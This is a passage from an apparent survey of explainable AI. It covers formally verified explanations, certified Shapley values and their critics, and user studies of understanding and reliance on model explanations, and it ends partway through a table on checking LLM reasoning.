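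People usually read additive models by plotting each component from sample points, but a plot can miss a narrow dip that would reverse the decision. Bassan and colleagues tested this by replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The program then finished in 5 to 7 seconds, but only 31% of its explanations on CREDIT and 25% on HELOC were sufficient.

Purely additive models can't represent interactions in the score, such as an extra penalty for a large loan that applies only when income is low. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) adds components that depend on several features at once, and proves that finding the smallest explanation is then as hard as for general neural networks, even if each component uses at most a fixed number of features.

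They offer two ways around this. One is to restrict the interactions so that the features fall into small, separate clusters. A program can then treat each cluster as a single component and still find the smallest explanation.

The other is to require an explanation to pass a stricter test than sufficiency. Suppose two components share a free feature. At value 0 they contribute −2 and 3, and at value 1 they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the prediction doesn't change. The stricter test lets each component use a different value of the shared feature, which makes a total of −4 possible, so it rejects the explanation. The test never accepts an insufficient set, but it may reject the smallest sufficient one.

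On German credit data, explanations for the models with separate clusters contained 31% of the features on average and took 216 seconds to compute. Delete-and-verify in the sensitivity order returned 55% of the features and took 1,620 seconds. With the stricter test, on a model that allowed all pairs of features to interact, the average was 65%. All these results allow the free features to change only within a small radius of 0.1. Refaeli and colleagues also tried components with up to four features on bike-sharing data. Accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.0%, but the search became much harder.

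### Explanations aimed at one rival class

A sufficient explanation for a traffic sign's classification has to rule out every other class, even when confusing the two would be harmless. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argue that verifiers should concentrate on dangerous mistakes. A network might be closest to confusing a stop sign with "no passing", but confusing it with "60 km/h" would be far worse.

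Their tool, ViTaX, lets a user name the rival class. It ranks the features by how strongly they could move the network towards that class, then looks for the longest stretch from the top of the ranking that can change safely. Unlike in a sufficient explanation, the listed features are the ones that vary, and all the others stay fixed. For a set $A$ of features, original class $y$ and rival $t$, the verifier proves

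$$\min_{x'} f_y(x') > \max_{x'} f_t(x')$$

where $x'$ ranges over inputs that differ from the original only in $A$ and by at most $\varepsilon$.

In an example with 16 ranked features, the verifier tests the top 16, 8, 4, 6 and 5 in turn, and only the top 4 and top 5 pass. The user learns that the network will still score "stop" above "60 km/h" if the five most sensitive features change by up to $\varepsilon$.

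This is useful to someone worried about one particular error, but the claim is narrow. The network could still choose a third class. An optional condition would rule that out, but Wang and colleagues didn't include it in their evaluation. The proof also doesn't cover dirt or glare that changes the whole sign, because it holds the remaining pixels fixed.

### Certified Shapley values and the logicians' objection

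Verifiers can also put guaranteed bounds on Shapley values. For the loan applicant with all three features, fixing her credit history adds between 3/8 and 1/2 to the average output, so the Shapley value of her credit history must also lie in that range.

To narrow this down, a program can split the cases by whether income is already fixed. History always adds 1/2 when income is fixed, and between 3/8 and 1/2 when it isn't. Each group has half the total weight, so the Shapley value lies between 7/16 and 1/2. Splitting the unresolved group once more gives the exact value, 11/24.

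Boetius and colleagues use this idea in their program VeriSHAP, where a verifier bounds a whole group of cases at once. Dividing a digit classifier's input image into 64 patches gives more than $10^{19}$ sets of patches, but VeriSHAP found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds because the score stayed the same across many of those sets. Results on tables of data were more mixed. The program found exact values for a dataset with 25 features in 316 seconds. On a dataset with 60 features, it got within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds but couldn't get within 1% in ten minutes. It also failed to find tight bounds for three datasets with fewer than 60 features. On German credit data, it took 20 seconds, while going through all the sets took 9.

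Even exact Shapley values can poorly reflect which features determined a prediction. Logicians, notably Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang, call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient explanation. They object that Shapley values can give irrelevant features more weight than relevant ones.

Suppose, for example, that a model sets credit limits from history and income. Everyone with a good history gets 1,000 euros. With a poor history, the limit is 0 for a low income and 4,000 euros for a high one. A model could learn this odd rule from odd data. An applicant with a good history and a low income gets 1,000 euros. Her history alone is sufficient to determine her limit, so her income is irrelevant. The average limit over the four profiles is 1,500 euros, and each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the features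 can be added.

| Order | Credit to history | Credit to income |
|---|---|---|
| History first | 1,000 − 1,500 = −500 | 1,000 − 1,000 = 0 |
| Income first | 1,000 − 500 = 500 | 500 − 1,500 = −1,000 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | −500 |

The feature that determines her limit gets 0, and the irrelevant one gets −500. The arithmetic is correct, so certified bounds would only confirm these numbers.

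Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the values are meant to divide up the difference between this applicant's limit and the average, not to test relevance, and fixing a low income does reduce the average from 1,500 to 500 euros. Relevance is also a crude standard because it treats all possible inputs alike, so one strange profile among a billion can be enough to make a feature relevant.

The reply works for someone who wants a comparison with the average, but it doesn't help an employee who makes the easy mistake of reading the longest bar in a SHAP chart as the feature that decided the case. One fix is to change the quantity that the Shapley calculation divides, so that a set of features has value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the credit-limit example, history then gets 1 and income gets 0. For the loan applicant with all three features, history gets 2/3 and income and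 loan size get 1/6 each. But the program then has to check whether each set is sufficient, which brings back the heavy computation that verification requires.

### Where a correct proof falls short

A proved explanation can be too large for a person to use as a reason. The MNIST explanations above still contained about 204 of the image's 784 pixels at the time limit. A smaller radius gives shorter explanations, but only because the proof covers a smaller range of changes. If no change within the radius can alter the prediction, even the empty set of pixels is a sufficient explanation.

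This seems to happen in practice. On the breast-cancer data, Refaeli and colleagues' explanations for models with separate clusters contained 1.6% of the features on average. The usual version of that dataset has 30 features, so the average explanation contained about half a feature, and more than half of the explanations must have been empty. An empty explanation is good evidence that the prediction is stable, but it doesn't give a doctor any reason for the prediction.

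Another problem is that the free features can take combinations that never occur. Suppose a model would refuse a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The explanation for a 20-year-old's approval may then have to include her work experience solely to rule out an applicant who can't exist.

Restricting the proof to realistic inputs causes a different error, because the explanation can then include a feature that the model ignores. The repaired loan model, $H \land I$, ignores loan size. But if, as before, customers with a high income always ask for small loans and the others never do, then {H, L} is sufficient for approval among these customers.

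A sufficient explanation may not exist when inputs vary in size, as texts and molecules do, although the complete input is always sufficient when the number of features is fixed. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studies inputs that vary in size. It defines an explanation as a part of the input, which is sufficient if every input that contains that part gets the same label. For example, the review "great" is positive, but the negative review "not great" contains it, so even the complete review "great" isn't a sufficient explanation for its label.

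Weinbauer and colleagues proved that sufficient explanations exist for all inputs exactly when no input is part of another input with a different label. Nine of the ten datasets they examined do not meet this condition, so no explanation method can give a sufficient explanation for every input if the classifier labels those datasets correctly. In MUTAG, a dataset about whether molecules cause mutations, 14% of the molecules are part of a molecule with the opposite label. The figure for the film-review dataset SST-2 is 21%, but SST-2 includes many fragments of longer sentences, which makes such overlaps more likely.

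A weaker test only deletes parts of the original input and checks that the label stays the same. Weinbauer and colleagues show that some explanation always passes this test, but it may be worthless. For example, deleting parts of a network of points and links can't create a loop, so a single point passes as an explanation of why a network has no loops.

A proved explanation can also be short, realistic and true of a decision that the model shouldn't have made. For the applicant with a good history, a low income and a small loan, the only subset-minimal explanation is {H, L}, but the approval breaks the bank's policy. An employee who knows the policy can discover this from the proof, because if history and loan size guarantee approval whatever the income, the model must approve some people with low incomes. For the applicant with all three features, however, delete-and-verify returns {H, L}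 or {H, I} depending on the order in which it tries to delete features, and {H, I} looks compliant. Someone who wanted to hide the breach from an auditor could run the program with loan size before income and provide only the correct proof for {H, I}.

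## What it means to understand a prediction

Suppose the auditor accepts the proof for {H, I} and concludes that the model approves only people with a good history and a high income. The explanation is true and she could repeat it, but she is wrong about how the model treats low-income customers. Whether she understands the approval depends on the task she is given.

Researchers can test a user's understanding by having her predict the model's output for an applicant she hasn't seen. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), following Doshi-Velez and Kim, calls this forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, she has to change one attribute so that the model's prediction changes. Some studies instead show her an edited input and ask what the model will do. Researchers can also ask her which features the model uses, or have her rate her own understanding, usually on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7.

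### Passing one test and failing another

The next table shows how well four people with different beliefs about the loan model predict its decisions for eight profiles and the effects of twelve single edits (four pairs of profiles for each feature). A person gets an edit right if she knows whether it changes the decision.

| What the person believes | Features named | Profiles right | Edits right |
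|---|---|---|---|
| Only credit history matters | 1 of 3 | 7 of 8 | 9 of 12 |
| Approval takes a good history and a high income | 2 of 3 | 7 of 8 | 9 of 12 |
| Approval takes all three features | 3 of 3 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| The model refuses everyone | 0 of 3 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 12 |

The person who names all three features predicts fewer profiles correctly than the one who names only credit history. She also does worse on edits than someone who thinks the model refuses everyone. Scores also depend on the test cases. If the only questions are about the applicant with all three features, the person who names only credit history gets every edit right. Any of the four could sincerely rate her own understanding 7 out of 7.

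The auditor's belief is the one in the second row. Someone could form it without seeing any explanation, by knowing the bank's policy and assuming that banks favor applicants with good credit histories. A score of 7 out of 8 is therefore weak evidence that an explanation taught her anything.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ruled out prior knowledge by inventing a task. A simulated AI sorted artificial time series into two classes, and a heat map marked the stretch of the curve that supposedly determined the class. Their 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more. Four groups saw heat maps that overlapped by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the stretch that actually determined the class.

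Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but they did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct heat maps, only some people predicted well above chance, so many readers can learn little from a faithful explanation. In an exploratory analysis, Baer and colleagues also found participants who predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, like the person in the first row of the table.

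### Talking about an explanation instead of rereading it

The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) found mixed results on whether interactive explanations improve understanding. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) reports one of the clearer positive results. Its 120 participants, all students or staff at a university, saw five images that three classifiers had labelled identically. Each label came with an explanation from either LIME or Grad-CAM, which lays a heat map over the image. Participants had to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. The classifiers' accuracies were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%, and guessing would succeed a third of the time.

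Half of the participants then chatted about an example explanation with what they believed was an AI system, but a human expert typed the replies. The other half studied the static explanation for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation. Afterwards everyone repeated the test.

| Explanation and activity | Correct choices, before → after | Self-rated understanding (1–7), before → after |
|---|---|---|
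| LIME, conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.03 → 5.30 |
| LIME, reading | 37% → 40% | 4.57 → 4.60 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.17 → 5.43 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% → 79% | 4.07 → 4.40 |

For both methods, conversation raises scores by 12 percentage points more than reading does. The difference is statistically significant but modest, at about 0.6 of a question on a five-question test.

This test may not measure understanding of the classifiers. Zhang, Yang and Li chose images for which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation, to find out whether people could use an explanation that contained useful information. A participant who learned to choose the highlighting that covers the animal and avoids the background would do well. The same rule would mislead her if the explanation was unfaithful, or if an accurate classifier relied on odd cues. Participants got better at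 reading good explanations of this type.

The transcripts suggest why rereading didn't help. Several participants thought that the heat map recorded actual heat, and one wondered how the system could measure an animal's temperature from a photo. Others mistook LIME for the classifier. Someone could study the heat map for a long time and still hold a misconception like this, but an expert can correct it in one reply.

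### Choosing questions instead of reading a report

Comparing an expert with a page of text doesn't isolate the effect of interaction, because the expert can answer anything and so has more to offer. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues came closer in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (2024) by giving two groups the same explanations of a random forest that predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. One group clicked on questions from a fixed list and got scripted answers in a chat window. The other got all the answers at once in a report, in the same order as the list.

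Participants first judged ten people with no information about the model, which measured their prior intuition. Cheng and colleagues did not include this step in an earlier experiment, so they couldn't tell how much of their participants' performance was due to the explanations. In the learning phase, participants predicted the income class of ten people, saw the model's prediction and the explanations each time, and then predicted the outcome for a slightly edited version of the same person. Finally, they returned to the original ten people and predicted the model's output without any help.

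The groups didn't differ in intuition, but the question-asking group scored higher at the end (Mann–Whitney U = 998, p = 0.004). With groups of 53 and 54 people, this U means a randomly chosen question-asker would outscore a randomly chosen report reader about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The reported p-value matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test gives roughly 0.007, which is still statistically significant.

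The exclusions are more worrying. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people and analysed 107. Among others, they excluded participants who justified an answer in the final test with "Work Life Balance", a random attribute that the explanations always ranked last. They treated this as a sign of inattention, but it could also mean that the participant hadn't understood the model, and understanding is what the study was meant to measure.

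The participants with the best final scores asked more questions than those with the worst, especially about what would happen if a single feature changed. They tended to start with the most important features and then test them one at a time. Asking about specific features correlated with understanding (r = 0.51), although more motivated people may have both asked more and learned more. Yet both the best and worst performers rated the single-feature answers as the least useful.

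### Studies of tools for non-programmers and clinicians

Two studies from 2026 are closer to everyday use, but they provide less evidence about understanding. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo et al., 2026) added explanations to DashAI, a program for training models without writing code. Users could generate partial dependence plots, Kernel SHAP values and a ranking of features by how much the model's performance drops when their values are shuffled. Ten novices and ten machine-learning experts tried it. Half went through the methods one at a time, and half viewed them together.

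Between 80% and 100% of participants completed each explanation task. Their median rating of the explanations was 4 or 5 out of 5 on every item, and the two ways of presenting the methods made no significant difference (p = 0.38). Novices seemed more satisfied than experts (p = 0.082), who were more critical of missing detail. Abarca and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved people's sense that they could predict the model. But nobody used the program without explanations, and nobody had to predict an output, so the study mainly shows that people can use the program and like it.

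*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compares a dialogue assistant with a dashboard for explaining a decision tree that predicts heart disease. Each participant used both tools, which offered SHAP values, counterfactuals and what-if edits. The researchers excluded five of the ten recruits from the analysis because their questionnaires showed signs of AI assistance or other dishonest participation for the payment.

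All five participants answered correctly with both the assistant and the dashboard when asked for a patient's prediction and for the effect of one edit. When asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five named the correct feature with the assistant. With the dashboard, all five named the feature that ranked highest for the model overall, because the dashboard displayed the local and global rankings next to each other. Two of them noted that they weren't sure which ranking the question was about.

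Participants rated their understanding higher with the assistant than with the dashboard, by a median of two points on a five-point scale. Yet when asked to describe the predictive model, a decision tree, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the chat. The dashboard had no chatbot to confuse with the decision tree. The study had only five participants, so these are observations about what can go wrong, and Barbu and colleagues avoid statistical tests. All three participants who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined the assistant and the dashboard.

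### Where the gains come from

Extra time alone probably doesn't explain the gain from conversation, since the readers in the image-classifier study had as much time as the average conversation took and barely improved. Time could still have mattered in the income study, which didn't fix how long each group spent on the explanations.

Extra information is a stronger candidate. In the image-classifier study, participants asked the expert 397 questions. Of these, 153 were about machine learning in general and 186 were about explanation methods and how they work, while only 16 were about reading the diagrams. Much of the conversation therefore covered introductory material that the readers didn't get.

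The teacher can also be a chatbot. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with LLaVA-1.5, an off-the-shelf model that handles images and text, and EMCEE, a version of it trained on synthetic conversations about explanations. Averaged over four explanation methods, correct choices rose by 21 percentage points after a chat with EMCEE, 8 points after a chat with LLaVA-1.5 and 2 points after reading. Only five of the 60 participants were assigned to each combination of method and activity, so the individual figures are very uncertain. Still, both chatbots allowed free conversation, and the one that gave more accurate answers helped more. Raters judged 80% to 87% of EMCEE's sampled answers factually correct, depending on the type of question, compared with 70% to 77% for LLaVA-1.5.

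*SimXAI* (2026) describes a similar effect in TalkToModel. With a better conversational component, users in 30 sessions answered more questions about explanations correctly and needed fewer steps. The study compared two dialogue systems, so it is evidence that better dialogue helps users, but it doesn't show that dialogue helps more than a well-written page.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a chat with a well-written page. The 42 participants studied a readable model that predicts bike rentals, and all of them saw plots of how each feature contributed. One group could also ask a language model questions, and the other could consult written answers to common questions from a pretest. Later, without help, the chat group answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly and the other group 47% (p = 0.63).

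Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change this result much. But the 95% confidence interval implied by their figures runs from about 9 points worse with chat to 15 points better, which includes the 12-point gain in the image-classifier study. Participants also made only modest use of the available help. The result is compatible with the idea that people mostly benefit from getting their questions answered, and that a page can provide this benefit by anticipating those questions, but it doesn't establish it.

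Missing information can't explain the result of the income study, though, because the report contained every answer. Choosing questions may make people think about what they don't know, or it may just be easier to absorb one answer at a time than a full report. To test which explanation is right, a study could give a third group another participant's questions and answers one by one, without letting them choose. If that group did as well as the people who chose, the benefit would come from getting answers one at a time.

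### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many studies test whether people understand a model by doing little more than asking them, which is the simplest method but is prone to bias. People think they understand mechanisms in more detail than they do, which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts that participants felt they knew how a bicycle or a zip works until they had to explain it in detail, when their confidence collapsed. Chromik and colleagues later found the same pattern with explanations of AI models. Users felt they understood a model but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

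A rating can't detect this illusion because it records how sure someone feels, and the illusion distorts that feeling. The auditor who believes that approval takes a high income feels as sure as someone who has read the model's actual rule, so both would give the same rating. Most of the evidence she sees will also support her belief, because it is right about seven of the eight profiles.

In the experiments above, participants' ratings of their own understanding did not always match their performance. After their conversations, the LIME and Grad-CAM groups rated their understanding almost equally, at 5.30 and 5.43, although one chose the right classifier 53% of the time and the other 92%. In the income study, the question-askers understood the model better than the report readers but didn't rate their understanding any higher. Baer and colleagues found that ratings correlated with prediction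 accuracy only when the heat maps were fully correct. Outside an experiment, users rarely know whether heat maps are fully correct.

Ratings have some value. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants best understood the stated content of the types of explanation they found easy. The greater problem is what an explanation leaves out. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) warns against unwarranted generalisations from what an explanation conveys to what it leaves open. The auditor made this mistake when she took the proof for {H, I} to mean that a high income is necessary.

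More explanation may not solve this problem. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) cautions that extra material may only make a system feel more trustworthy. Kruschel and colleagues, citing He and colleagues' loan-approval experiment, raise the risk that a fluent chatbot could make the problem worse.

The original experiments exposed the illusion by giving people a task they expected to manage and couldn't. An interface can set such a task by having users predict the model's output before they see it, as Mindlin and colleagues did throughout their learning phase. If the auditor has to predict the decision for a customer with a good history, a low income and a small loan, she will say "refuse", and then see that the model approves.

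## When an explanation helps a person reject a wrong answer

Someone who can predict all eight of the loan model's decisions still has to decide which to accept, because even a model she understands perfectly may approve a customer who then defaults.

Researchers call it over-reliance when a person accepts a wrong prediction and under-reliance when she rejects a right one. On a common definition, her reliance is appropriate if she does neither. A harder goal is complementary performance, where the person and the model together make better decisions than either would alone. If a bank cares only about accuracy and its employees don't reach this goal with a model, it would do at least as well by leaving the decisions to the employees alone or the model alone, whichever is more accurate.

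### Judging reliance by outcome or by strategy

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to the common definition of appropriate reliance. Suppose an employee reviews two identical loan applications and accepts the model's prediction that both customers will repay, but only one does. By the common definition, she was right to accept one prediction and wrong to accept the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which she should accept a prediction when she can expect the model to do better than she would. If she is right 60% of the time and the model 99.999% of the time, accepting its answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

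The best strategy depends on what she knows. If she knows only the two track records, she should always defer to whichever has the better record, and the team then can't do better than that one alone. To improve on it, she needs information about the case in front of her. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it often fails there. An employee might know that the model rarely approves a bad customer, and so check only its refusals. An explanation could also provide such information, but Fok and Weld think it seldom adds much.

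Relying on a model appropriately also doesn't guarantee good performance. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a model chooses among 1,000 labels for an image and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people tell without error whether it is right. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, accepts the right answers and labels the remaining images herself, which gives $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 82\%$. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, gets 55% in the same way. Both rely on the model almost perfectly by the outcome standard, but Avery's final accuracy is much higher. Fok and Weld therefore recommend measuring the team's overall performance.

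### People and models of similar skill

By 2020, many papers had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in the studies they tabulated, the model alone did better than people working with it. For example, in a study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0%, and people with the model's help 74.6%. When the model is so much better than people, anything that persuades them to agree with it will raise their scores, so these results don't show that the explanations helped anyone recognise a mistake.

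Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 participants in which the model was about as accurate as a person. Participants judged whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. On the beer reviews, the model was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the model's prediction and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. When LIME highlights of the most influential words were added, accuracy was 88%, not significantly different (p = 0.24).

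In the other two tasks, teams also beat both the person alone and the model alone, but explanations brought no significant improvement over showing the model's confidence. This was true even when a person, rather than software, prepared the explanations.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the model's mistakes there were so obvious that participants, who got feedback after every answer, learned to ignore the model.

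These teams beat the model because a confidence score gave people some idea of when to think for themselves. Complementary performance is therefore possible without any explanation, and an explanation is worth showing only if it helps more than a confidence score does.

### Fok and Weld's argument

Fok and Weld, who both worked on that study, offer a general reason for its result in a later paper. Their first premise is that an explanation improves a single decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the answer is right with less effort than finding it herself. They call this property verifiability.

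A maze shows how an explanation can help a person reject a wrong answer. If a model only names an exit, a person can trust it, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If the model also draws a path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. Many hard computing problems also have answers that are easier to check than to find. It can take a very long time to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once.

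Suppose the model gives a correct path in 70 of 100 mazes, and a person alone solves 80%. She accepts the 70 valid paths and solves the other 30 mazes herself, which gives

$$70 + 0.8 \times 30 = 94$$

correct answers. That is better than either could do alone, even though the model is worse at mazes than she is.

The calculation assumes that she never misjudges a path, and that the mazes the model fails are no harder for her than the others. If she overlooks half of the illegal paths, she accepts 15 wrong answers and solves 12 of the other 15 mazes, for a total of 82, which is still more than the 80 she solves without the model. If she checks perfectly but the 20 mazes she can't solve are all among the model's 30 failures, she solves only 10 of those 30 and ends up with 80 again. Perfect checking never makes her worse off, but she gains only if the model can solve some mazes that she can't.

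The second premise is that most explanations describe how the model reached its answer instead of helping anyone check it. The loan applicant's Shapley value of 11/24 for credit history correctly describes the model, but it doesn't establish whether she will repay. Explanations in the same format can also differ in whether they let a reader check the answer. If a system answers "Ulm" when someone asks where Einstein was born, and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can check the answer from the highlight alone. If a system calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer went on to call the film terrible.

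The third premise is that in most decision tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to check. Whether a customer repays or a prisoner reoffends depends partly on later events that no one has recorded. Even a proved explanation of an approval doesn't show whether the customer will repay. The employee can easily check whether the approval follows the bank's policy, but needs only the customer's income for that, not the explanation. The person also needs enough knowledge to recognise a correct answer, so an explanation that one reader can check may be useless to another.

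If all three premises hold, explanations should rarely produce complementary performance. Fok and Weld support this with a 29-entry table of earlier experiments.

| Does the explanation make the answer checkable? | Does the team beat both the person and the model? | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but it also does so without explanations | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The five successes involve trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The failures include predictions of income, reoffending and loan defaults, mostly explained with feature attributions.

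The perfect separation is impressive but calls for caution. Fok and Weld decided which explanations count as checkable after the results were known, and knowing that an explanation worked can make it seem checkable. At least one success, the trivia study, is also doubtful. The earlier review by Bansal and colleagues, which Fok and Weld co-authored, didn't count it as complementary because the model outperformed even top players.

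The explanations were interactive in both of the successful multiple-choice experiments. One experiment used questions about long texts, a type of task on which fixed written justifications had failed in another study. This fits the idea that asking further questions can sometimes let people check an answer they otherwise couldn't, but two experiments with different systems can't establish it.

### Answers that are only partly checkable

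Explanations vary in how much they help a person check an answer. Fok and Weld expect that a drawing of 90% of the path through a maze would still help, because the person would only have to find the rest. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites some evidence for this from a study in which people were less likely to accept wrong answers when shown partial solutions than when shown no explanation, and least likely when shown complete solutions.

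A small change to the question can remove the benefit. Suppose the model must say which of three exits is closest, and it draws a path to one of them. The person can check that the path is legal, but not that the other exits are further away. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest path to all three would restore the benefit. That seems right only if the person can trust that each path is the shortest, since drawing one path to an exit doesn't rule out a shorter one.

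In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) directly tested the role of effort. In their first experiment, 340 people had to find which of four exits to a maze was the true one, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

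The drawn path reduced over-reliance only in the hardest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. In 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions about equally often with and without the path. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking a suggestion against the benefit of being right. Solving a small maze takes little more work than checking a suggestion, so the path saves little effort.

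Their later experiments support this account (the whole series had 731 participants). Written directions such as "left, up, right, up" take more effort to follow than a drawn line, and reduced over-reliance less. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. Over-reliance is therefore partly a choice about effort, and an interface can influence it by making answers easier to check. But these mazes are an unusually favourable case because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, whereas an explanation of a wrong loan decision may look reasonable.

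### Rejecting an answer because its reason is bad

An explanation may also help by exposing an absurd reason. If a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, a doctor has grounds to disregard the diagnosis even before she knows whether the patient is ill.

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases and a doctor working alone is right in 75. In 20 of the cases, the explanation shows that the model relied on a bad reason, and the model is right in only 10 of those. The doctor accepts the other 80 predictions, of which 70 are right, and decides the 20 suspicious cases herself. If she is as accurate on them as usual, she gets 15 right. The total is then 85, which is more than either she or the model gets alone, even though none of the explanations let her verify an answer.

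So the first premise is too strong if "only" means without exception. Fok and Weld accept that explanations have sometimes worked in this way when the errors were glaring. They think such cases are rare because a model often makes a mistake for a reason that looks sensible, so the explanation doesn't arouse suspicion, and because it can also be right for a bad reason. If the model in the example were right in 16 of the 20 suspicious cases, the doctor would get $64 + 15 = 79$ correct answers, one fewer than the model alone. Spotting a bad reason helps her only if the model makes more mistakes in such cases than she would.

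Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions and set aside auditing, where someone may need a description of the model's process. An auditor can spot the loan model's policy breach from the explanation "good history and small loan", even if the customer repays. Faithfulness also matters more to an auditor. A person in a maze can use any valid path, even if the model found the exit another way, but an auditor who gets a false account of the loan model may miss the breach.

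### Questioning a model about loans

The largest test of interactive explanations for loan decisions fits Fok and Weld's argument well. He et al. gave 306 participants ten loan applications each. Participants judged each application on their own, then saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. The model was correct on seven of the ten.

One group saw only the prediction. Another could also use a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and what-if edits. Two groups got the same explanations from chatbots operated mainly with buttons, and one of these chatbots steered participants towards the features they had named as reasons for their own first decision. The last group could type any question to a GPT-4-based agent, which ran the explanation methods and described the results.

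| Group | Switched to the model's answer after disagreeing | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 31% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 57% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Button chatbot | 58% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Steering chatbot | 57% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| Language-model agent | 57% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

All four groups with explanations gave up right answers significantly more often than the group that saw only the prediction. The agent's users did so most often, and significantly more often than the dashboard's users. They also spent almost three times as long on the study as the prediction-only group, with practically the same accuracy. The differences in accuracy between the groups weren't significant.

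The figures for how often people kept a right answer are rough because each person saw only three wrong predictions. He et al. added the agent group later, outside their registered plan, so the comparison with that group is weaker evidence than the others.

No group reached 70%, the score of someone who always accepted the model's answer. In a pilot, people without any help were right about 60% of the time. If their errors were independent of the model's, both would be right in 42 of 100 applications and both wrong in 12. They would disagree in the other 46, where the model would be right 28 times and the person 18 times. Someone who switched to the model's answer in a random half of the disagreements would be right $42 + 14 + 9 = 65$ times. The participants switched 52% of the time and were right 64.5% of the time. The independence assumption is a simplification, but the match suggests that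 the explanations did little to help people decide when to switch.

Their behaviour looks more reasonable by the strategy standard. Someone who knew that she was right 60% of the time and the model 70% would do best to switch to the model's answer whenever they disagreed, unless she had further information about the case. Some of what counts as over-reliance by outcome would then be reasonable deference. The explanations took up time and attention without supplying such information. A SHAP chart or a counterfactual describes the model, and none of the five methods lets anyone check whether a borrower is creditworthy.

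In their summary, He and colleagues credit the chatbot with better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the averages leaned only slightly that way and the differences between the chatbots and the dashboard weren't significant. The clearest result on understanding is that the agent's users did significantly worse than every other group with explanations on an objective measure, which compared the three features each participant considered most influential with the model's SHAP ranking.

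People who scored higher on knowing the right features made more accurate final decisions (a correlation of 0.33), but they were also less likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice (−0.30). He and colleagues suspect that the interfaces created an illusion of explanatory depth. Another possibility is that people also deferred to the agent because it was fluent. Some users asked it whether the applicant was creditworthy, and they had no way to check the reply.

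### Finding planted mistakes

Mathematical solutions are much easier to check than loan predictions, because each step either follows or doesn't. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a better display helps people check such solutions. In the study, 125 university students each judged whether ten solutions to word problems were correct and identified the wrong step in any they rejected. One group read the reasoning as ordinary text. The others stepped through it as highlighted text, code-like instructions, or a graph with arrows connecting the quantities in the problem.

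| Format | Correct or incorrect, judged rightly | Wrong step found | Average time per solution |
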